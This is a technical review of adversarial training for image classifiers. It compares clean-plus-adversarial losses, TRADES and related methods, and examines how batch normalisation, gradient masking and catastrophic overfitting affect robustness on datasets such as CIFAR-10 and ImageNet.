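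This was not conclusive, because Kannan and colleagues said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The released model was also trained on clean images with the pairing penalty, without the mixed minibatches that the paper mainly recommended. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained their own models with and without pairing, using either half clean images or none. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255, twice the usual size, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet).

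| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half clean | 99.1% / 88.2% | 73.8% / 7.3% | 46.3% / 9.4% |
| Half clean, with pairing | 98.3% / 89.9% | 70.4% / 10.5% | 45.2% / 13.5% |
| Pure adversarial | 98.9% / 88.0% | 65.7% / 6.7% | 41.2% / 16.3% |
| Pure adversarial, with pairing | 98.4% / 85.7% | 65.7% / 6.4% | 37.0% / 16.5% |

Pairing raised accuracy under attack on all three datasets when half the images were clean, but it did not help pure adversarial training. This may be because the composite loss at α = 0.5 contains only half of the sensitivity penalty, and pairing restores some of it. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether pairing adds real robustness or just makes the loss surface harder to attack.

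The rows without pairing directly compare α = 0.5 with α = 0, and the result depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, removing the clean images lowered clean accuracy by 8.1 points and did not improve accuracy under attack, where the difference of 0.6 points is well within chance for 1,000 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, removing them lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points and raised accuracy under attack by 6.9.

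The Tiny ImageNet gain appeared only under the strong attack, which took 400 steps from each of 100 random starts. Under a single ten-step attack, the two networks scored 25.1% and 25.5%, and a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that adding clean images to training did not reduce robustness.

### TRADES

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the clean label loss but replaces the adversarial one. It starts from an exact split of the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get the network to misclassify:

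robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Label loss on the clean image stands in for the first term. For the second, TRADES measures how far the attack can move the network's predictions:

L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over x′ in the ε-ball of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, and the penalty weight β is written 1/λ in the original paper. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

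KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log( pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′) )

The composite loss has a penalty of almost the same form as the one in TRADES. With cross-entropy, the attack adds log( p_y(x) / p_y(x′) ) to the loss, which is the log ratio for the correct class alone. TRADES averages the log ratio over all the classes, weighted by the clean predictions. The two penalties are nearly equal when the network is nearly certain of the right answer on the clean image.

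The increase in label loss and the divergence differ most on images that the network already gets wrong. Suppose there are two classes and an attack halves the probability of the correct one. The label loss rises by 0.69 whatever the starting probability. The divergence is 0.45 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, but only 0.02 if it falls from 0.1 to 0.05. In TRADES, such images therefore affect training mainly through the clean label loss. This fits the definition of boundary error, which excludes images that are already misclassified before the attack.

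The attack inside the training loop now maximises the divergence instead of the label loss. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy. Because the penalty does not use the label, unlabelled images can contribute to it.

TRADES also allows a much stronger penalty. Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 and β = 6 in their main experiments. In the composite loss, a penalty weight of 6 would require α = −5.

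In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim sort training methods by whether they minimise the adversarial loss alone or add a penalty to the clean loss, as TRADES does. MART (2020) combines the two. It applies a label loss only to the adversarial example, and the clean image affects training only through a TRADES-style divergence between the network's predictions on the two images. This divergence has more weight when the network is unsure of the clean image's label.

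### Varying the weight

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten values of β. The table gives results for five of those values against 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD at ε = 0.1 on MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD | MNIST clean | MNIST under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
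| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the tradeoff between robust and clean accuracy gets steadily worse as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed, probably because the task is easy enough for the network to do well on both clean and adversarial images.

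Every value in such a sweep normally requires a separate training run. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by making the weight an input to the network. During training, each image gets a randomly chosen adversarial weight, 1 − α in the notation used here, which is also used in that image's loss. After training, the user sets the weight to choose a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one network ranged from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy at its most robust setting to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy at the setting with the highest clean accuracy.

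Gaining the last 2.6 points of clean accuracy thus reduced robustness by about 25 points. The results came close to those of networks trained separately with fixed weights, and sometimes beat them, so this large drop is not just a side effect of sharing one network. Wang and colleagues tested mainly with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, so the robustness figures are probably too high. The method also needed separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images.

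Instead of varying α, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the training perturbation budget at random from a set that includes zero, which leaves the example clean, and varies the weight given to zero. Doubling that weight slightly raised clean accuracy in two networks but had no consistent effect on robustness. A small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. A wider network's clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

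Two papers on distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions, also support a small clean share. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that a modest weight on clean images improved clean accuracy with little loss of robust accuracy, while a large one sharply reduced accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. *MMT-ARD* (2025) used separate teachers for clean and adversarial images to train a model that handles both images and text. The best balance, 63.88% clean and 34.42% robust accuracy, came from weighting the adversarial and clean teachers 3 to 0.5, a clean share of about 14%. Both papers mix teachers' predictions instead of label losses, so their best weights may not apply to α.

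### Can the clean weight be negative?

An α below zero gives the sensitivity penalty a weight above 1. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar, but sets the weights automatically during training. For each minibatch, it computes three gradients with respect to the network's weights: one from the clean images, one from the adversarial examples, and one from the adversarial examples after adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which temporarily shifts the network's weights to raise the loss.

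The method takes a tiny trial step along each gradient and measures how the scores on the adversarial examples change. It then uses the combination predicted to improve those scores most. The three coefficients must sum to 1 and stay within a radius R, but they can be negative. On CIFAR-10, the clean coefficient was negative for most minibatches from the start and soon for nearly all of them.

Ye and colleagues trained all the networks below on the same schedule and tested them at ε = 8/255:

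| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure adversarial (PGD) | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

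In separate runs they fixed the clean coefficient by hand. A mildly negative value gave higher PGD accuracy than zero, and a strongly negative one raised it further but lowered clean accuracy. The AutoAttack results, however, give reason to doubt that strong subtraction helps. As R grows, PGD accuracy rises but AutoAttack accuracy falls, and at R = 1.2 AutoAttack accuracy is lower than with AWP alone. Much of the apparent gain must therefore come from making PGD less effective.

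At R = 0.8, ExGrad was 1.1 points more accurate than AWP on clean images and about as accurate under AutoAttack. Although ExGrad subtracts the clean gradient, the combined update usually still lowers the clean loss because the adversarial gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean one.

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD for TRADES with β = 6, almost ten points more than the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. In the table, where both methods use the same schedule and the test is stronger, TRADES with β = 6 beats pure adversarial training by 0.4 points under AutoAttack and 1.2 points on clean images. The networks and attacks differ between the two comparisons, but most of the original gap probably came from something other than the loss.

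### When practitioners drop the clean term

Pure adversarial training is the default for PGD, as Wang and colleagues noted in 2020. It follows the min-max problem directly, whereas adding a clean loss changes the goal, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed out in their critique of logit pairing. Dropping the clean loss also reduces the compute needed for each update and leaves one fewer setting to tune. Pure adversarial training makes the most sense when robust accuracy under a strong attack matters most, as the Tiny ImageNet result illustrates.

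The clean term is more useful when most inputs will be unaltered and a few points of clean accuracy matter. Kurakin and colleagues kept it for ImageNet, and noted that earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had replaced whole minibatches with adversarial examples. Small experiments still use the 2014 mixed loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) trains its toy models with α = 0.5 to balance clean and robust accuracy.

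Another reason to keep the clean loss is that networks trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step attacks, and sometimes lose clean accuracy too. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) adds a clean loss to counter this because, in theory, the mixture makes the training objective smoother. It also tries TRADES, which replaces the hard labels for adversarial examples with the network's predictions on the clean examples.

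## What happens to batch normalisation when clean and adversarial images are mixed?

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, a type of layer that speeds up and steadies training. It makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the minibatch, some of which may be adversarial when training uses a composite loss. The losses of separate images are therefore related, although the composite loss adds them up as if they were independent.

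### The four steps

Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears across the image. Batch normalisation treats every channel separately:

1. Compute the mean μ and variance σ² of the channel's values over the minibatch.
2. Replace each value a with (a − μ)/σ, which gives the channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
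3. Multiply by a scale γ and add a shift b, both of which the network learns like any other weight.
4. Keep running averages of μ and σ² during training, and use them instead of the minibatch's own values at test time.

Because of step 4, a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. But using the running averages assumes that a test image resembles the training images, and *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) argues that adversarial noise breaks this assumption.

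Suppose a channel takes the values 0 and 2 on two clean images, and 4 and 8 on two adversarial ones. If each pair is normalised separately, it becomes −1 and 1. If all four values are normalised together, their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation is 2.96, so the clean pair becomes −1.18 and −0.51 and the adversarial pair becomes 0.17 and 1.52. Neither pair is then centred on zero, and no single scale and shift can map both pairs to −1 and 1.

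Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless recommended mixing. Earlier adversarial training had used small models without batch normalisation. When they added it for ImageNet, they found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same minibatch. They did not say why, but alternating between clean and adversarial minibatches could be worse. With alternation, the running averages in the example would settle near a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.5. At test time the clean pair would become −2.21 and −0.95, although the later layers had always received −1 and 1 during training. Their networks resisted only one-step attacks, so the results could not show whether mixing harms robustness to stronger ones.

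### Taking the clean images out

Xie and Yuille (2019) tested this in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with α = 0.5 and ε = 16/255, using 30 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They then kept all the adversarial images and removed a growing share of the clean ones. The test attacks also targeted random wrong classes.

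| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Accuracy, 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Under a ten-step attack, the full mixture looks better than pure adversarial training on both counts, but under 2,000 steps it is 18.3 points worse. Its accuracy was still falling, from 26.6% at 500 steps to 20.9% at 2,000, while that of pure adversarial training had levelled off. This slow decline looks like gradient masking. However, results did not worsen steadily as the share of clean images rose, since keeping 60% of them was worse than keeping all of them.

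Mixed training also depended far more on a strong training attack. When the training attack used five steps instead of 30, mixed training's accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 0.0%, compared with 35.9% for pure adversarial training.

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation for the poor robustness of mixed training. They proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, so statistics computed on a mixture suit neither, as in the example above. At ε = 8/255, however, mixed training did stay robust in their tests.

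### Separate normalisation

To test their explanation, Xie and Yuille gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each kind of image. They borrowed this design from AdvProp, which *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced as a way to improve clean accuracy by training on adversarial examples. AdvProp generates the adversarial images by attacking the network with the adversarial set of layers in use. It then sends the clean minibatch through the clean set and the adversarial minibatch through the adversarial set, adds the two losses and updates the weights. The two kinds of image share all the other layers. In one large network, the second set increased the number of parameters by only 0.5%.

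With the adversarial set of batch normalisation layers, Xie and Yuille's network reached 38.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, almost as high as with pure adversarial training. With the clean set, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% of standard training. It could not achieve both results at once, because its clean accuracy with the adversarial set was only 64.4%.

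A network with separate batch normalisation sets for clean and adversarial images has to use one of them at test time, when nothing marks an incoming image as clean or adversarial. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 8/255 in which the adversarial set gave 82.77% accuracy on clean images and 46.19% under AutoAttack, while the clean set gave 94.91% and 0.10%.

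At test time, AdvProp always uses the clean set of batch normalisation layers because it aims only at clean accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) separates the layers only during training and uses the adversarial set for every image at test time. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) blended the two sets in a 26-layer ImageNet network. Giving the adversarial set 90% of the weight produced 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% accuracy under a version of PGD, while using only the clean set produced 69.71% and 0%.

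Always using the adversarial set loses most of the benefit expected from the clean images. Xie and Yuille's network gained 2.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy compared with pure adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures are no more encouraging. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% under AutoAttack for pure adversarial training with the same type of network and nearly the same training recipe.

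### Statistics, or scale and shift?

Using separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images gives each kind its own means and variances, and also its own scales and shifts. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested these two differences separately on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. A 50-layer network with shared means and variances but separate scales and shifts matched one with fully separate layers, at more than 34% robust accuracy. When the scales and shifts were shared too, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

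Zhang and colleagues tested both parts of the design on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, using the adversarial set wherever there are two sets.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% / 7.03% | 93.70% / 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% / 46.19% | 61.84% / 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% / 44.63% | 60.02% / 23.43% |
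| Separate | Shared | 85.49% / 42.96% | 55.91% / 10.64% |

The first row casts doubt on Xie and Yuille's exception for small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the fully shared network scored 49.75% under ten-step PGD, close to the others, and its weakness showed only under AutoAttack.

Separate scales and shifts recover nearly all the robustness at both budgets. This result alone does not refute the two-distribution explanation, because a scale and shift can undo the effect of unsuitable statistics. In the earlier example, with the mixed mean and standard deviation, a scale of γ = 2.96 and a shift of b = 2.5 return the clean pair to −1 and 1, and γ = 1.48 and b = −1.25 do the same for the adversarial pair.

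Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment that required no retraining. They took the network with fully separate batch normalisation layers, kept the adversarial scales and shifts, and recomputed the statistics by running clean images through them. AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 46.55%, slightly higher than the original 46.19%. With the clean scales and shifts, accuracy was zero whichever images supplied the statistics. The robustness therefore depends on the scales and shifts, and using clean statistics does not reduce it.

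Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Xie and Yuille's arguments. Xie and Yuille had plotted the normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images and found them far apart. But each layer's statistics depend on the scales and shifts in earlier layers, which also differed between the two kinds of image. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both, the gap nearly vanished. In a standard network, adversarial perturbations of 16/255 moved the statistics about as much as random noise of that size, although the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6% and the attack lowered it to zero.

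The statistics still matter somewhat. At 8/255, separating only the statistics raised AutoAttack accuracy from 7.03% to 42.96%, which is hard to explain if clean and adversarial images have nearly the same statistics. That network also came close to removing the need to choose between clean and adversarial statistics at test time, because with the clean statistics it scored 89.22% on clean images and 42.95% under AutoAttack. At 16/255, using the clean statistics left no robustness.

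Zhang and colleagues propose that the conflict is between two tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, which compete for the same weights, rather than between two distributions. If so, the separate parameters could be anywhere in the network. Separate final layers with shared batch normalisation reached 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, well above 0.48% but below fully separate normalisation.

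Adding a divergence penalty like the one in TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60% without any separate parameters, though clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%. A fully shared network can therefore be robust at this budget, and the equally weighted loss may have put too little pressure on it to become robust.

Scales and shifts also cannot make a network robust if its other weights do not support robustness. Xie and Yuille fine-tuned only the batch normalisation layers of a purely adversarially trained network on clean images, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Fine-tuning the same layers of a standard network on adversarial images gave 0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. On the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, obtained moderate robustness by fine-tuning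 only the normalisation layers of a standard network, but not by training only those layers in a network with random weights.

### Which mode should the attack use?

Batch normalisation also complicates the attack during training. If the network is in training mode, it normalises each attack step with the minibatch's own statistics and updates the running averages. A ten-step attack therefore adds ten batches of unfinished adversarial examples to the averages for every finished one. In evaluation mode, the network uses the running averages without updating them.

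Published code differs in which batch normalisation mode it uses while generating adversarial examples for training. Mądry and colleagues used training mode, and the original TRADES code used evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using pure adversarial training on six types of network. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy in all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.35 points in either direction. With TRADES on a wide network, it raised clean accuracy from 84.04% to 85.48% and left AutoAttack accuracy at 53.8%.

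They recommend evaluation mode because the unfinished adversarial examples distort the running averages. Clean accuracy may also be higher because evaluation mode slightly weakens the training attack, which targets the network as normalised by the running averages, while the weight update uses minibatch statistics. Accuracy under ten-step PGD did fall in four of the six networks, by at most 0.6 points.

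These effects are small compared with those of some other settings. In the same study, changing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update, moved AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%.

Xie and Yuille used the running averages for the weight updates too during the last ten epochs, because they had noticed that minibatch variances still differed from the running variances late in training. This raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2% with pure adversarial training, and from 38.3% to 39.9% with mixed training and separate batch normalisation layers.

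### Networks without batch normalisation

Other normalisation layers use only the values from a single image. Layer normalisation pools all the channels, group normalisation pools groups of channels, and instance normalisation normalises each channel separately. If mixed batch statistics were the whole problem, any of these layers should solve it.

Xie and Yuille's results suggested that mixed training can produce a robust network when it uses group normalisation. Their network reached 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% under the 2,000-step attack. But when Rebuffi and colleagues trained a network with shared group or layer normalisation on ImageNet, it lost almost all its robustness. They attribute the disagreement to their attack, which succeeds with any wrong class and is therefore harder to resist than one that must reach a particular class.

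Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10, to varying degrees. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 16/255 after mixed training. The vision transformer, a different design, cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

| Network and normalisation | Shared scale and shift | Separate scale and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, batch (separate statistics too in the last column) | 0.48% | 22.51% |
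| Convolutional, instance | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Convolutional, layer | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| Convolutional, group | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 1.84% | 12.44% |

Batch normalisation makes the problem worse in convolutional networks, but it also occurs in vision transformers. Rebuffi and colleagues found an even clearer failure on ImageNet, where a fully shared vision transformer trained with α = 0.5 scored 82.37% on clean images and 0% under 40-step PGD at ε = 4/255. With pure adversarial training, the same network scored 76.88% on clean images and 56.19% under the same attack.

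Giving a vision transformer separate class tokens for clean and adversarial images fixed most of the problem without changing the normalisation layers. A class token is an extra learned vector that the network processes along with the image patches. The second token added only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, and with the adversarial token the network reached 77.69% clean and 49.87% robust accuracy. Averaging the two tokens in different proportions gave a smooth range of compromises between clean and robust accuracy, so a user could pick one setting for all images. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks failed.

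Wang and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and standardised the network's weights instead. On ImageNet with equal loss weights and ε = 8/255, their 50-layer network reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 9.36% under a shortened AutoAttack, versus 59.28% and 6.23% with batch normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues object that removing the layers hurts robustness to stronger attacks. The batch-normalised baseline also seems weak, since Xie and Yuille's mixed training kept 78.0% clean accuracy at twice the ε, though with a deeper network and targeted attacks.

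Separate parameters help only if the training attack is strong enough. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their vision transformer with a two-step PGD attack. When they switched to either of two one-step methods, its robust accuracy with the adversarial token fell from 49.87% to 0.00%, and its clean accuracy with the clean token fell below that of standard training.

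## Why can training on one-step attacks fail?

Rebuffi and colleagues' vision transformer lost all its robustness when they trained it with a one-step attack instead of a two-step attack. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let t measure how far an image has moved along the FGSM direction, from the clean image at t = 0 to the full step at t = 1, and suppose the loss along that line is 4t(1 − t).

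The slope at the clean image is 4, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 at the end of the step, but the actual loss there is 0. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to t = 0.25, where the loss is 0.75, and then to t = 0.5, where the loss is 1. The slope there is zero, so PGD stops.

A cross-entropy loss of 1 means that the correct class has a probability of only 0.37. With two classes, the network would misclassify every point between about t = 0.22 and t = 0.78. But one-step training computes the adversarial loss only at t = 1, where it is already as low as it can go, so nothing in the update pushes the bump down. (The curve is idealised, since cross-entropy never quite reaches zero.)

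### Label leaking

FGSM examples can also reveal the true label. FGSM uses that label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels carries information about it, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with FGSM examples, it classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly but 87.0% of FGSM examples at ε = 16/255, so the attack raised its accuracy.

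They called this label leaking. A label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without it. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier also leaked labels, but at most 79 out of 10,000, too few to notice among its other errors.

The effect disappeared when the attack instead stepped towards the least likely class, a step that doesn't require the true label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM based on the true label.

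Preventing leakage did not make the network robust. The table compares standard training with mixed training on clean images and one-step adversarial examples that target the least likely class. The basic iterative attack takes many small steps that raise the loss on the true label.

| Test attack | Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Standard | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
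| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Standard | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Standard | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The network trained on one-step attacks looks almost as accurate under the one-step attack as on clean images, but under the basic iterative attack it is slightly less accurate than a network with no adversarial training.

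### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to find out why. They pointed out that a flexible enough network can reach a low one-step loss in two ways. Its loss can be low everywhere in the ε-ball, which is the intended solution. Or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the gradient there leads the attack to a harmless point, as in the worked example. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum.

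Their measurements suggest that training had found something close to the degenerate solution. The one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on a standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not simply vanished.

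Two further results are hard to explain if the network had only learned to resist one-step attacks. Perturbations computed on it were also weak against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 network had an error rate of 31.1% on perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.2% on those computed on its standard version. The adversarially trained network also made more errors on perturbations borrowed from Inception v4 (36.3%) than on those computed from its own gradients (26.6%). Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier had shown a milder version of this pattern.

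Taking a small random step before the gradient step moved the attack past the region where the gradient was misleading, and raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% at the same ε. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was more useful than the gradient near the image.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations. Half of each minibatch still consisted of clean examples.

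For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training lowered the error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 34.5% to 27.0%, and raised the clean error rate only from 19.8% to 20.2%. It also reduced the masking, as the one-step attack achieved 14% of the iterative attack's loss instead of 8%. The network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. But attackers who had the weights and used iterative or random-start attacks did about as well as they had without ensemble training, so the method mainly protects against transferred attacks.

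### A sudden collapse

A network can enter the degenerate state partway through training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM often gains real robustness for many epochs and then loses it within one or two. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, as in ordinary overfitting, so robust accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training set.

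Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in a network trained only on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

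The paper also measures gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at a clean image and at a random point in its ε-ball. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball. During the collapse, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. An untrained network of this type starts at about 0.85, which explains why FGSM works well early in training.

Even a shallow network can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

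The collapse is easy to detect with a multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one training minibatch at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the size of the perturbations that a multi-step attack produced, which shrank as the collapse set in. The shrinkage was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time. Another sign is FGSM accuracy rising above clean accuracy, as it did in Kurakin and colleagues' label-leaking network, and checking for this takes almost no computation.

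### The gap between the image and the full step

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) looked for the hidden errors by testing 100 points along the line between each clean image and the same image after the full FGSM step. They used only images that the network classified correctly at both ends, and measured distortion as the share of these images with at least one misclassified point on the line. The image in the worked example would count as distorted.

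In a network trained with random-start FGSM, distortion appeared at epoch 22, as PGD accuracy collapsed. The distortion disappeared around epoch 45 and the network regained its robustness, but lost it permanently after about epoch 72. Networks trained with two-step PGD or seven-step TRADES never showed distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found misclassified intervals of this kind in an FGSM-trained network.

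The timing is strong evidence that the distortion and the collapse are linked, but it doesn't show whether the distortion causes the collapse or is only how the collapse appears along one line. Kim and colleagues' remedy, which is relevant to this question, keeps the FGSM direction but checks several points along it and trains on the nearest misclassified one. In the worked example, with four evenly spaced checkpoints, it would train on t = 0.25.

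This prevented the collapse for all 200 epochs. Reducing the perturbation size equally for every image, to match the method's average size in each epoch, did not prevent it, so the benefit came from finding the right distance for each image. With three checkpoints, the network reached 33.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.3% under AutoAttack after 3.9 hours of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 40.5% and 39.4% in 11.1 hours, so the method was still less robust even though it avoided the collapse.

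### Why do random starts help?

Tramèr and colleagues had tried training on their random-start attack, but their MNIST network scored only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues changed the details. They drew the starting point uniformly from the whole ε-ball, took a full-sized gradient step, and clipped the result back into the ball. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with only adversarial examples in the loss, they obtained these results under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

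| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from the previous minibatch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
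| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best random-start run took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. Early stopping preserves some robustness when a run fails, but it greatly lowers clean accuracy because training ends before the network has finished learning.

At least on MNIST, random starts give real robustness rather than another case of masking. Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with exact verification, which proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. At ε = 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the random-start network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

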